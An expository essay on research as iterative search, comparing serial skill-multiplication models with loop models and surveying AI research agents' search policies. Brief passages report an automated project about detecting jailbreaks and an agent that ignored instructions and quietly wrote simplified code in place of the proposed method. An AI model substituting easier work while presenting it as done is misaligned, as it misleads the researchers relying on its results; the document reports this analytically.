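# Machine learning research as iterative search, and what that does to models that chain skills together

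## The serial model of research ability

Research in machine learning, the study of programs that improve at a task by learning from data, is mostly experimental. A researcher thinks of a change to a model, its training method or its training data, writes the code, trains the model and measures whether the change helped. Evaluators increasingly want to predict whether a given person or AI system could complete such a project. A common shortcut is to split research into skills, test each one separately and multiply the scores.

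The split has some basis in how researchers describe their work. For *Automation of AI R&D*, a report from the research institute Epoch AI, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their working days and sorted their answers into six areas: creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running experiments, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Designing experiments includes most of the programming, from prototyping to debugging. Six of the eight stressed the importance of planning and choosing hypotheses, but their descriptions suggest that this part is quick. They spend most of their time on engineering and debugging.

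An AI research agent can now do part of this work. It consists of a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text to write prose and code), a set of tools, and a control program that runs experiments and returns the results to the model. *FML-bench* (2026), a set of 18 research tasks for comparing such agents, describes a typical setup. The agent proposes an idea based on earlier results, a code editor makes the change, the changed program runs, and the agent uses the measurements to make its next proposal. Autoresearch, a system that *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) cites as an example, repeats a shorter cycle of code change, short training run and measured improvement.

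Researchers, human or artificial, usually split their evaluation data into validation data, which they use repeatedly to choose between versions of a model, and test data, which they do not look at until they have chosen. Repeated selection favours versions that happen to suit the validation data, so the validation score tends to overstate the chosen version's performance. The difference between that version's validation and test scores is the validation-test gap.

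### Why evaluators test skills separately

A component skill is one separately measurable part of research ability, such as proposing hypotheses, implementing them or interpreting results. The practical reason to test components is that testing a whole project is slow and expensive, and someone has to decide what counts as success. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran one agent on 40 small research projects in *Qiushi Engine on AstaBench E2E-Bench-Hard*, and the average run lasted 9.66 hours and cost about 15 dollars. A coding exercise with a known answer takes far less time and money.

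Separate scores also show where a system is weak. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025), a suite of more than 2,400 problems built by the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, covers reading the literature, writing and running code, analysing data, and complete projects. Of the 57 agents tested, the best scored around 80% on questions about the scientific literature, but none scored above 34% on data analysis, a contrast that an overall average would have hidden. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) added a separate module for generating ideas while the same language model went on writing the code. The average score on 51 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, rose from 50.6 to 58.5, which suggests that weak ideas had been lowering the scores.

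Owen notes that labour economists also generally analyse automation by task rather than by whole occupation, so a list of tasks is the natural place to start.

Research has no natural number of components, so the length of the list is a choice. *ResearchGym* (2026) groups existing benchmarks (standard problem sets with a scoring procedure) under ideation, engineering and reproduction of published results, with a separate category for research that goes from idea to experiment and back. *ARE-bench* (2026) divides the work much more finely. Its tasks include checking an experimental design, acquiring data, verifying that they are the right data, configuring a run, resuming a run and recording the metrics. The number of components matters when a serial model multiplies their success rates to estimate overall research ability.

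### Multiplying the scores

A composition model is a rule that predicts performance on a whole project from scores on component skills. The serial model is the simplest one in use. If a project needs k skills and the researcher succeeds at them with probabilities p1, p2 and so on up to pk, the probability P that the project succeeds is

P = p1 × p2 × ... × pk

Suppose a research project takes five skills: proposing a hypothesis, designing an experiment, implementing it, running it and interpreting the result. If a researcher succeeds at each of them four times in five, then P = 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.33, so a researcher who is good at each skill still fails about two projects in three.

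Under this formula, P can never exceed the lowest score in the list, so four skills at 0.9 and one at 0.2 give only 0.13. Improving a single skill helps little when the others stay the same. If all five are at 0.8, raising one to 0.9 lifts P from 0.33 to 0.37. For the whole project to succeed four times in five, each of the five skills would need a score of about 0.96. P also depends on how many skills the evaluator divides the work into. If the evaluator splits implementation into writing code and debugging it, and scores each at 0.8, P drops from 0.33 to 0.26, although the researcher's ability hasn't changed.

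Behind the multiplication lies a picture of how a project runs, and it makes four assumptions:

1. The project uses each skill once. There is one hypothesis, one implementation and one reading of the results.
2. The order is fixed, and it is the same for every project.
3. A failure at any step ends the project.
4. Nothing that the researcher learns later alters an earlier step. A surprising result cannot change the hypothesis that led to it.

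For multiplication to give the right answer, each p must also be the chance of success at that step *given that all the earlier steps succeeded*. Scores from separate tests don't measure this, because the tests use unrelated problems and each problem starts from clean materials that the tester supplied, while a step in real research starts from whatever the previous step produced.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) shows how much this can matter, although it concerns long sequences of calls to software services rather than research. It tested agents on single segments of work and then on chains of the same segments. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single segments. For chains of twenty, the product rule predicts a pass rate of about 35%, but the model passed 72.7%. Part of the difference comes from the grading, which checked only the final outcome and the earlier steps on which it depended. The rest comes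 from clustering. A model that handles the early segments in a given software environment tends to handle the later ones, so failures are concentrated in a few chains. There is no obvious reason why research should be free of such clustering.

The serial model can also be too optimistic. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of work on how agents fail, reports that agents which get most individual steps right often fail the combined task, and that long runs may go wrong more often than a constant error rate would imply. It suggests that this is because most agents are poor at noticing and undoing early mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) collects figures from an earlier coding agent, SWE-agent, that fit this explanation. The agent's edits to code eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. These figures are observational,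 and harder tasks may account for some of the drop. Still, the serial model treats a failed step as the end of the work, whereas SWE-agent often recovered from a failed edit, though with a lower chance of success than before.

The serial model is still appealing because it is simple enough for a quick, rough calculation. It needs only one score per skill, which benchmarks already supply, whereas a richer model would need records of how projects unfold. It also follows the order of a typical paper, which moves from a question to a method, then to experiments and results, and covers each once. Papers leave out a lot, however. One of Owen's interviewees, who spent much of the time dealing with faults in large computing clusters, remarked that a typical research paper would not mention most of that work.

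Some automated systems have followed the same order. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reconstructs the development of one that starts from an existing paper and ends with executed experiments. A serial model is a fair first description of such a system because its stages ran largely in sequence, although it could use results to refine its work within the experimental stage. The system's developers listed the lack of a route from implementation back to ideation as an open challenge.

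### The linear model of innovation

Students of technology have already had a similar argument about innovation as a whole. In the linear model of innovation, research leads to development, then production, then marketing. Kline and Rosenberg objected in *An Overview of Innovation* (1986) that this model has no feedback paths. They wrote that all-knowing engineers might get a design right the first time, but real ones work with poor information and need the failures to learn what to build.

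Their replacement, the chain-linked model, keeps a central chain from design through development and production to marketing, but adds feedback links between the stages, including links from users back to the next round of design. Science sits alongside the chain instead of at its head, so people at any stage can draw on it. In Kline and Rosenberg's example, someone who wants a carburettor that burns less fuel first asks whether a known device would do, then turns to colleagues, the literature and specialists, and starts new research only if all of these fail. In this model, research often begins partway through the design work, when a problem requires it.

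The chain-linked model became a standard reference, and the linear model it criticized was widely scorned. Some scholars then began to ask who had ever believed in the linear model. The historian Edgerton, in *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*, answers that no serious analyst had. He argues that academics invented it, mostly in the 1980s, as an account of what earlier policymakers supposedly thought. Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo (2008), in *In Defence of the Linear Model*, complain that critics rarely define the model precisely, and judge it to a considerable extent a straw man.

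That reply goes a little too far. *The Greening of Technology and Models of Innovation* (Freeman, 1996) agrees that clear statements by believers are hard to find, but finds an outline of the model in *Science, the Endless Frontier*, the 1945 report in which Vannevar Bush proposed what became the US National Science Foundation. Edgerton denies that the model is there. The foundation's second annual report is stronger evidence. It describes a "technological sequence" of basic research, applied research and development, in which "each of the successive stages depends upon the preceding" (quoted in Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear*). Few researchers may have believed this literally, but an agency that funded research stated it in an official report.

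### Does anyone hold the serial model?

Hardly anyone seems to use the serial model as a description of research. Owen's interviewees moved back and forth between their tasks, and Owen leaves open how automating single tasks would translate into faster projects. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* introduces multiplying the success probabilities of independent steps as a "familiar illustration", in which an agent that is right 99% of the time at each step has less than an even chance of completing 69 steps without error. It then turns to a model in which agents can detect and repair their mistakes.

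Bragg and colleagues do use the serial model for arithmetic, though. They had agents carry out complete small research projects and scored them on the share of required steps completed. The best averages were about 70%, but almost no project was complete. They explained this by multiplying the chances of completing each step. With about ten steps at 70% each, the chance of completing them all is 0.7 to the tenth power, or roughly 3%. The highest rate of full completion they observed was 5%.

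A newer result seems to fit even better. Qiushi Engine, the agent that Li and colleagues tested, met 416 of 507 requirements (82.1%) on the harder version of these projects, which average 12.7 requirements each. The product rule predicts that it would complete about 8% of the projects, and it completed 4 of 40, or 10%.

This does not show that the serial model works. With only 40 projects, four successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 3% and 24%. A larger problem is that the 82.1% already includes the benefit of repair, so it does not measure skills that the agent used once, in order. A language model judged the finished report, code and output files, after the agent had been free to return to earlier phases. The agent's logs list 184 repair states over the 40 runs. The calculation therefore relates the finished parts of a project to the finished whole. A forecaster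 who has only separate test scores for coding, ideation and analysis has to predict the outcome of a project that has not yet begun, and these figures do not test that kind of prediction.

The serial model differs somewhat from the linear model in innovation studies, whose critics had trouble finding people who stated it. The serial model is easy to find, usually as one line of arithmetic. Nobody offers that line as a theory of research, so it deserves criticism as a calculation.

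The alternative is a loop model, a composition model in which a result can send the project back to an earlier skill. It drops the four assumptions, so a researcher may use a skill many times, in an order that depends on the results, and may continue after a failure and rewrite the hypothesis. Five scores of 0.8 are then not enough to determine the answer, which also depends on how many attempts the researcher can make and whether the researcher can tell a good result from a bad one.

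## How often real projects go back and start again

Several researchers have collected figures on training runs, laboratory results, computing budgets and machine-generated ideas in real projects. These figures mix three patterns that affect a composition model in different ways.

Repeating means doing a step again without changing the plan, such as retraining a model with a different setting. Returning means going back to an earlier step because of a result and changing a decision made there, such as rewriting the hypothesis after a failed experiment. Abandoning means giving up a direction before it has produced what the researcher wanted.

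An evaluator can often fit repetition into the serial model by treating all the tries as one step and scoring the skill on whether it eventually succeeds. Returning to an earlier step is harder to fit, because the order of the steps then depends on the results, and later findings change earlier decisions. Abandoning a direction fits the model if the project had only one, but not if the researcher carries on with another.

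### Repeating a step

Reports of the cost of training a machine learning model usually cover only the finished version. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) estimated the cost of the whole development process from the logs of every training job behind one of Strubell's earlier papers. That paper, which won a best-paper award at the language-processing conference EMNLP, presented a program that analyses the grammar of a sentence and works out who did what to whom.

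Training for the project took 172 days and 4,789 jobs. The shortest job lasted three minutes, which suggests the program crashed, and the longest lasted nine days. The jobs used about 27 years of processor time in total, equivalent to about 60 graphics processors running continuously for almost six months. Strubell and colleagues estimated that renting this much computing would cost $103,000 to $350,000, compared with $52 to $175 for training a single model.

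The figure of 4,789 jobs overstates how often the team went back and started again. The jobs belonged to 123 grid searches, in which researchers pick a few values for each of several settings and train a model for every combination. An average search contained 39 jobs, and the team could plan all 39 before starting the first. In a serial model, each search can therefore reasonably count as one use of the skill of running experiments. Counted that way, the team used the skill 123 times, or about five times a week.

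Some of those searches were probably routine too. Strubell and colleagues estimate that tuning the model for a new dataset takes 24 jobs. The project took about 200 times as many, so one round of tuning accounts for very little of the total, but the team may have tuned many versions of the model without changing its main idea. The paper is good evidence of repetition on a large scale. But it doesn't sort the searches by purpose or report how many versions the team dropped, so we can't tell from it how often the team went back or abandoned an approach.

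Writing code also involves a lot of repetition, judging by Owen's interviews with AI researchers. One interviewee expected a fairly complex training method to need about five rounds of debugging, and estimated that debugging takes up about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the code first fails. Another had spent at least a month implementing and testing variants of sparse attention, a technique that reduces the computing a language model needs. These are recollections from a handful of people, so the numbers are only illustrative. A test that scores a programmer's first attempt measures something rather different from the ability to get a program working in five rounds.

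Whether debugging counts as repeating a step or returning to an earlier one depends on how the evaluator divides the work. Owen treats debugging as part of designing experiments, so fixing a bug repeats work within that step. If coding and debugging were separate steps, the same fix would take the researcher back from debugging to coding.

A team that trains a very large model can't run the full training thousands of times, so it does much of its experimenting at smaller scales. Company spending gives a rough idea of how much. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final training runs, which produce the models a company releases, with the company's total spending on computing for research and development. At OpenAI in 2024, final runs accounted for about $500 million of the $5 billion total, or 9.6%. The share was 12.3%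 at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

These percentages are rough. Epoch AI based the OpenAI total on press reports about documents that investors had received in September 2024, so the last quarter of the year was a projection. The documents gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion. Assuming three would raise the total to $6 billion and lower the share of final runs to about 8%, so the choice makes little difference. The MiniMax figure is less certain because much of it rests on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. All three percentages measure money, not calculations performed. Experiments tend to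 leave processors idle more often than final runs do, so the final runs' share of computing is probably higher.

The bigger difficulty is that the remaining money paid for synthetic data (training material that a model generates) and unreleased models as well as experiments. Some of the unreleased models may have been abandoned directions, but a company can produce synthetic data without going back at all. Even if a company planned all its experiments at the start and then did a single final run, its accounts would look much the same. Denain and Wu's percentages show that the final run is a small part of the work, but not how often a result changed the plan.

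### Returning to an earlier step

Counting how often projects go back requires a record of what researchers do after they see a result. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar made such a record in three molecular biology laboratories at a US university by attending and taping their weekly meetings. He and his co-authors analysed 12 of the meetings, covering 28 projects, 165 experiments and 417 results, in *Theory and Data Interactions of the Scientific Mind* (Fugelsang, Stein and colleagues, 2004). More than half of the results, 223, went against the scientists' predictions.

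A result that matched the prediction typically led to the next experiment in a planned sequence, much as in the serial model. When a result was unexpected, the scientists usually blamed the method first, for example a wrong incubation temperature. They did this in 196 of the 223 cases and looked first to the theory in only 27. They followed up 154 of the unexpected results, and the surprise appeared again in 84 cases. They were then more willing to believe it, offering theoretical explanations for 51 of the 84 and still blaming the method for 33.

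Running the same experiment again is repetition. Scientists who change the method return to the design of the experiment, and those who reconsider the theory go back further, to the hypothesis. The paper doesn't report how many of the 154 follow-ups used a modified method, so it gives no separate count of returns to the design. Between 51 and 78 of the 223 surprises, roughly a quarter to a third, led the scientists to reconsider the theory. The range depends on how many of the 27 early cases are also among the 51 later ones.

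The projects still continued, averaging about 15 results each. More than half of all results went against prediction, so a rule that ended a project at its first surprise would have left few of them running. The scientists also had a reason to be cautious about changing the theory. In interviews after the meetings, they indicated that they knew how often experimental methods go wrong, so a single odd result was weak evidence against a theory.

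The exact proportions from molecular biology may not hold in machine learning. People may also be more inclined to bring a puzzling result to a meeting than a dull one, which would inflate the share of surprises. Still, Times Higher Education reported that over half the experiments discussed in six years of Dunbar's recordings gave unexpected results, although those recordings may include the same 12 meetings.

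Owen's interviewees describe similar behaviour in machine learning but give no counts. A researcher implementing a new network design may run into a bug or a strange result, then start a small research project within the larger one by forming a hypothesis about the cause and devising an experiment to check it. Sometimes the answer just lets the original work resume, but sometimes it reveals something about the original question, and the larger project has to change too. This complicates the list of component skills, because a researcher who is debugging may be forming hypotheses and interpreting results, yet an evaluator would probably record all of it as implementation.

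One well-documented example of going back comes from an automated project. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) built a pipeline of six language-model agents meant to turn an idea into a finished paper, with a separate coding agent to run the experiments. When an experiment failed, the Revision Agent was supposed to choose between changing the idea, changing the hypotheses and getting advice from another language model.

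Trehan and Chopra tried four ideas, and one led to a published paper. That project began as a plan to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. The detector would ask the model for several answers to the same prompt and measure how much their meanings differed, on the theory that a jailbreak creates a conflict inside the model and makes its answers inconsistent. The first test went badly, so the Revision Agent changed the project to investigate why the detector failed. Seven new hypotheses replaced the original five. One was that the detector would do worse on models with stronger safety training. The finished paper explained that this happens because such models often refuse in nearly the same words each time, and the detector treats consistent answers as a sign that the prompt is harmless.

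Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors, accepted the resulting paper. Under the serial model, the project would have ended with the first test. People toned down the paper's claims and caught faulty outputs that the agents had missed, but the Revision Agent decided to change the question.

### Abandoning a direction

Trehan and Chopra's other three attempts failed, one during execution and two at evaluation. The one that failed during execution was about agents that learn to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in a card game. The coding agent kept going back to an outdated version of the game software, even after it was told to use another, and wrote simplified code in place of the proposed method.

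A second attempt was meant to combine a planning algorithm with a learned model of an unpredictable environment. Training was so slow that the program completed less than 1% of the required steps in an hour, so the coding agent replaced the planner with something simpler. The test environment then proved so easy that the new method and the baseline (the existing method used for comparison) both avoided every disaster, and the test could not show which was better. In the third failed attempt, the baseline performed 95% below established benchmarks. Among other faults, the code had been giving the learning algorithm dummy rewards instead of real ones.

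Both attempts that failed at evaluation had gone wrong earlier. In the planning project, the hypothesis was too simple and the test too easy. In the project with the broken baseline, the plan assumed that the learner could train on a fixed set of data, but the chosen method has to collect new data as it learns. A serial model counts both as failures at the last step they reached, while a loop model counts them as reasons to go back to the plan. In the planning project, the software did recommend better hypotheses and a harder test, but the attempt ended there.

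The Revision Agent seldom had a chance to act, because people stopped most of the failing experiments before they reached it. Some of those attempts might have succeeded after a revision, so the three failures out of four reflect people's decisions as much as the agents' ability to recover. The failure rate is also very uncertain because there were only four ideas.

Trehan and Chopra also learned from the failures. They chose the jailbreak idea partly because it avoided the complicated models and heavy computing that had caused trouble before, and they accepted some loss of novelty in exchange. They had started with one hypothesis per project, and found that even a small coding error could force the system to revise the whole idea. They switched to preparing several hypotheses, so that the idea could survive if one failed. Each failed attempt looks fairly serial on its own, but the four attempts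 together include a return, because experience with earlier projects changed how Trehan and Chopra selected and planned the later one.

*AutoResearch* (2026) describes an automated research system by the Infinite Evolution Lab at EvoMap, with much larger numbers. In one week on a single server with eight graphics processors, the system generated about 2,584 candidate ideas. Language models reviewed them, and each idea needed support from at least two of three reviewers. About 355 entered the queue for experiments, the system ran about 22 experiments, and about 14 ideas passed. The developers report these figures themselves.

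The paper doesn't explain why only 22 of the 355 queued ideas ran, so the drop may not reflect severe selection. Experiments usually take much longer than writing down ideas, and many of the remaining ideas may have been waiting for a free processor when the week ended, not rejected. The clearest rejections came at review, where more than 2,200 ideas dropped out before anyone had tested them.

The pass rates in this funnel (14%, 6% and 64%) multiply to about 0.5%, the share of the original ideas that passed. This is not evidence for the serial model, because the rates in any funnel multiply to the overall share. The 0.5% also doesn't measure research ability. If the 6% reflects a shortage of processors, a second server could raise it without improving the system's skills.

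The developers list feeding experimental results back into idea generation as future work, so the results of experiments did not influence later ideas. The system considered many ideas and discarded most of them, but at this level it still followed the fixed order of the serial model. A project can therefore drop many ideas without ever going back to an earlier stage.

*AutoResearch* did go back to earlier steps within the execution stage. In one test, it had to multiply large matrices within a time limit. Its first attempt was fast and accurate, but the timings varied too much. The system traced the variation to a confusion between processor time and elapsed time, corrected the measurement and ran the test again. On a Kaggle exercise in identifying tweets about real disasters, it raised its score from 0.763 to 0.805, against a target of 0.835, then stopped because the last few changes had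 barely helped. It kept the negative result. Because the reason for stopping was recorded, this is a clearer case of abandonment than the hundreds of ideas left in the queue.

### Work that never reaches a paper

Published papers are a poor source for counting restarts, because researchers mostly write up the version that worked. Trehan and Chopra complain that the final configurations in papers omit the practical knowledge needed to reach them, and that records of failed attempts are scarce. The abstract of their own jailbreak paper, for example, moves from a hypothesis to a test, a negative result and an explanation. It doesn't reveal that the project began with five hypotheses about a detector that was supposed to work, or that earlier ideas had failed.

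Logs recover part of the missing work, but the choice of project matters. Strubell and colleagues examined one that ended in a prize-winning paper, so its history can't show how often a team works for months and then drops a project. Dunbar's approach has an advantage here because he observed projects under way, before their outcomes were known.

It should be easier to study how often AI agents go back and start again, because their control programs can record every experiment as it happens, including those that never make it into a paper. Trehan and Chopra recommend keeping such records. Counting returns also requires recording which earlier result led to each new experiment.

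## Research described as a search problem

AI research agents need a record of past experiments to decide what to try next, so many developers have built one into the control program. These developers treat a project as a search through possible experiments. There are far more of these than anyone can run, and the agent has to find a good one within its budget, which is a limit on steps, time, computing or money. If every experiment suggests three follow-ups, the eighth round of follow-ups alone contains 6,561 experiments, which would take about nine months at an hour each.

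### Tasks, nodes and actions

Juneja, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the ARTS of Search for Automated Discovery*, define a machine learning task by four things:

- W0, the starting workspace, which holds the instructions, the data and a program that scores results
- m, the metric, such as the share of images that a model labels correctly
- s0, the baseline score, which the agent tries to beat
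- T, the budget, in this case a limit on elapsed time

The agent edits code in the workspace and submits it for scoring. A successful run returns a score and logs of what the program did. A failed run returns an error message and partial logs.

Each experiment becomes a node in the search tree, the record of everything the agent has tried. A node stores a hypothesis, the code that tests it, the logs and the score. It also stores a parent, the earlier experiment whose code served as the starting point. At every step the agent takes an action with three parts:

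action = (parent, hypothesis, code)

When the time runs out, the agent submits its best node. A failed experiment therefore uses some of the budget but doesn't end the project the way it would in the serial model.

Evaluators already test people and agents on proposing hypotheses and writing code. The usual lists of component skills leave out choosing a parent, the earlier experiment to build on. A test that starts every problem from clean materials can't measure this skill, because there are no earlier experiments to choose from.

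A serial project is the special case in which each new node's parent is always the most recent node, so the tree is a single line and the researcher never returns to an earlier experiment. The product formula describes an even narrower case, in which the researcher uses each skill once, so the line contains only one experiment after the start.

Several of the agents that Juneja and colleagues class as linear use earlier results to choose the next step, so the hypothesis can change along the way. But a bad early choice is hard to undo, because everything afterwards builds on it.

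### Operators

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, divide a research agent into operators, which make new nodes, and a search policy, which decides which node to build on next. Their full definition adds an evaluation signal (the score or judgement that tells the agent how well an experiment went), a rule for choosing the operator and a rule for stopping. They apply it to AIDE, an earlier agent with three main operators:

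- *Draft* writes a new solution from scratch, with a plan of a few sentences and a complete program.
- *Debug* takes a program that failed, diagnoses the error and repairs it.
- *Improve* makes exactly one measurable change to a program that works, for example to the model's design or its training schedule.

Limiting *improve* to one change makes the scores easier to interpret, since any difference in score between parent and child probably comes from that change or from chance. A single use of *improve* still takes several skills, because the agent has to think of the change, write the code and run it.

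The search tree also makes repeats and returns easier to count, since a debugging node is a repeat and an improvement to an older node is a return. Abandonment is harder to identify. A branch, or line of experiments descending from one earlier node, may stop growing because the agent gave up on it or because time ran out.

Some agents also have a *crossover* operator, which combines two earlier solutions. The new node has two parents, so the record is strictly a graph rather than a tree.

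### Search policies

Greedy search always builds on the best result so far. AIDE works this way once it has made a fixed number of drafts, except that it also goes back to failed programs to debug them.

Best-first tree search ranks the available nodes by an estimate of how promising they are and builds on the top one. Greedy search is the special case where the estimate is just the score. Some agents instead use a language model to judge the nodes, so an experiment with a modest score can be chosen if its training was going well.

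Monte Carlo tree search deliberately spends some of the budget on branches that look worse. It starts at the top of the tree and moves down one level at a time, each time choosing the child v with the highest value of

UCT(v) = Q(v) + c × √(ln N(u) / N(v))

Here u is the parent of v, N counts the scored experiments at or below a node, and Q is their average score. The first term favours branches that have scored well, while the second favours branches that the agent has rarely tried. The constant c sets the balance between them. When the search reaches a node without children, an operator creates some, and the search uses their scores to update N and Q for every node above them. Toledo and colleagues also add a tiny number to N(v) to avoid dividing by zero.

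The score in this formula can reflect running time as well as quality. In *MARS*, Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) multiply the score by a factor that penalises long runs. They point out that a 0.1% gain in accuracy is often useless in practice if training takes ten hours instead of one.

Evolutionary search keeps a population of solutions of fixed size. In Toledo and colleagues' version, the search chooses each parent with a probability equal to its score divided by the sum of all the scores. The agent improves one parent or combines two, and the offspring replace the weakest members of the population.

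### One small tree under two policies

Suppose an agent has to classify images and starts with two drafts. Draft A uses decision trees and scores 0.70, while draft B uses a neural network and scores 0.60. Greedy search and Monte Carlo tree search both start with A and make the same two improvements, C and D, but they make different choices after that.

| Node | Parent | Experiment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
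| Start | none | supplied workspace | 0.50 |
| A | Start | draft with decision trees | 0.70 |
| B | Start | draft with a neural network | 0.60 |
| C | A | add new features | 0.69 |
| D | A | use deeper trees | 0.71 |
| E (greedy) | D | use more trees | 0.72 |
| F (greedy) | E | slow the learning rate | 0.72 |
| E (Monte Carlo) | B | train for longer | 0.75 |
| F (Monte Carlo) | B | enlarge the network | 0.66 |

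Greedy search builds on D because its score of 0.71 is the best so far, and then builds on E. It never returns to the neural network and finishes with a score of 0.72.

For Monte Carlo tree search, take c = 0.25 and count the four scored experiments below the start. Branch A contains three of them, with an average of 0.70. Branch B contains one, with a score of 0.60. The formula gives

UCT(A) = 0.70 + 0.25 × √(ln 4 / 3) ≈ 0.87

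UCT(B) = 0.60 + 0.25 × √(ln 4 / 1) ≈ 0.89

The search therefore moves to B, even though B has the lowest score of the four. The network turns out to have needed longer training, and the project finishes with a score of 0.75. A linear search would have taken a different path even earlier, building D on C although C was worse than A.

These scores are invented, and with others the detour to B would have wasted two experiments. The result also depends on the scores' scale. Toledo and colleagues rescale them so that the lowest seen so far is 0 and the highest is 1. That rescaling would widen the gap between A and B here, so the same value of c would keep the search on branch A.

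### From a line to a tree in The AI Scientist

The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them, has used both designs. The Tokyo company Sakana AI developed it with academic partners. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the original system and its successor.

The original system started with working code that a person supplied. It chose an idea, planned up to five experiments and ran them in order. If a program crashed, the system tried up to four times to repair it. It kept notes on each result, which could inform later steps in the plan. Each idea still had its own single sequence of experiments, because the system didn't return to an earlier experiment to try a different next step.

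The successor writes its own starting code and searches a tree, expanding several nodes at once. With a set probability, it picks a faulty node to debug. Otherwise it picks a working node by best-first search, with GPT-4o judging the candidates on their scores, how their training went and the quality of their plots. A node can count as faulty even if its program ran, for example if another model found the plots misleading.

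This search has four stages: building a prototype, tuning its settings, carrying out the main research and running ablations (tests that remove or change one part to see how much it matters). Each stage has its own tree. At the end of a stage, a language model selects the most promising node as the starting point for the next stage and drops the rest. The project as a whole is therefore still linear, and a surprising ablation result doesn't reopen the prototype stage.

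Lu and colleagues found that larger trees led to papers with higher scores from their automated reviewer. This is evidence that running more experiments helps, but it doesn't show that a tree search works better than a linear sequence of experiments. Comparing the two versions of the system wouldn't show this either, because the second version also dropped the supplied code and used different language models.

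The team submitted three of the successor's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and one scored above the average acceptance threshold. People had selected the most promising outputs at each stage, so the search policy relied partly on human judgment.

### Testing operators and policies separately

Developers often change an agent's operators, policy and computing environment together, which makes it hard to tell which change helped. Toledo and colleagues changed them separately. They used MLE-bench, a benchmark of 75 past Kaggle competitions, and concentrated on the 22 in its smaller version, MLE-bench lite. An agent earns a medal if its solution reaches a threshold based on the original competition's results. Each attempt ran for up to 24 hours on one graphics processor. They ran each task 20 times with the language model DeepSeek R1 and 10 times with OpenAI's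 o3.

The first experiments kept AIDE's operators and replaced its greedy policy. Monte Carlo tree search made little difference, whether the exploration constant c was 0, 0.25 or 0.75. Evolutionary search brought no gain either.

Next they rewrote the operators. They prompted the agent to propose simple ideas at first and more ambitious ones as a node gained children, and to reason at greater length. When drafting or improving, the agent saw only earlier attempts from the same parent, which encouraged it to try something different. When debugging, it saw the previous fixes in that chain so that it wouldn't undo and redo the same change.

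The new operators raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5% with the greedy policy unchanged. Switching to Monte Carlo tree search then brought it to about 47% with R1. The headline result, a rise from 39.6% to 47.7% for the best pairing of operators and policy, came mostly from the operators. This is probably because a policy can only choose which node to start from, and starting from a different node doesn't help much if *improve* keeps producing similar small changes.

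The study doesn't show exactly what made the new operators better. They produced about twice as much text per answer, so some of the gain may come from extra reasoning. The benefit of Monte Carlo tree search is also uncertain, since it won about as many medals as greedy search when both used o3. The ranking also depended on how long the agents ran. In a 90-hour extension, the greedy agent with the new operators peaked at about 53%, while the Monte Carlo agent began to decline after about 50 hours as it overfit its solutions to the validation data.

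The computing environment had a larger effect than the operators or the policy. AIDE with the model o1-preview won medals in 35.2% of attempts in earlier tests, while Toledo and colleagues' version of the same agent won them in 45.9% of attempts in their own environment.

Other comparisons also suggest that an elaborate policy doesn't guarantee success. In *FML-bench*, simple greedy search nearly matched the best tree-search agent. Juneja and colleagues compared a linear agent with the tree-search agent from Toledo and colleagues on 12 tasks from another benchmark, MLGym, and each agent had the better average on six. Each task had only three runs and some of the differences were tiny, but being able to go back evidently didn't give the tree-search agent a consistent advantage.

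### Scores of later systems

Later agents win many more medals. Toledo and colleagues' greedy agent with o3 had a medal rate of 31.6% on all 75 MLE-bench tasks. *ScienceFlow* (2026), from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, reports 70.2% on the full set and 80.3% on MLE-bench lite, where several competitors tie with it. *Pro² Agent* (2026) reports 70.7% on the full set in 24 hours and 76.0% in 48, but each figure comes from a single run.

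Better search doesn't explain all of this improvement, because the language models also improved and the hardware differed. The competitions are also public, and Toledo and colleagues warn that a model's training data may have contained information about them. The same applies to newer models.

An experiment with ScienceFlow gives more direct evidence about going back to earlier work. The agent saves working copies of its project. At certain points it decides whether to continue from the current copy or restore an older one, and whether to keep or change its approach. Without this mechanism, the medal rate on MLE-bench lite fell from 80.3% to 66.7%, averaged over three runs. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of restoring older work from the effect of changing approach. The agent switched in 92 of the 561 decisions recorded across 54 tasks, or about one in six.

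The choice of control program may matter less for a strong language model. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) compared four control programs that used the same model, GLM 5.2, on 30 MLE-bench tasks. Quality followed a similar course in all four, rising quickly in the first few hours and levelling off after five to ten hours, with occasional jumps later. With a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, an evolutionary system called MLEvolve had the best average, but its lead was within the uncertainty of the results.

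### Hypotheses and experiments as two searches

Psychologists were describing science as a search long before these agents existed. In *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar asked people to work out what the repeat key did on a programmable toy vehicle by writing short programs and watching the toy carry them out. The number entered after the key set how many of the preceding instructions the toy would repeat, and the toy repeated them once. Many participants assumed that the number set how many times the toy would repeat something.

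Klahr and Dunbar concluded that people search two spaces, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. A hypothesis suggests which experiment to run, and the result narrows the choice of hypotheses. Some participants thought of the correct rule and then tested it. Others ran out of ideas and tried programs without a particular hypothesis until the results suggested one.

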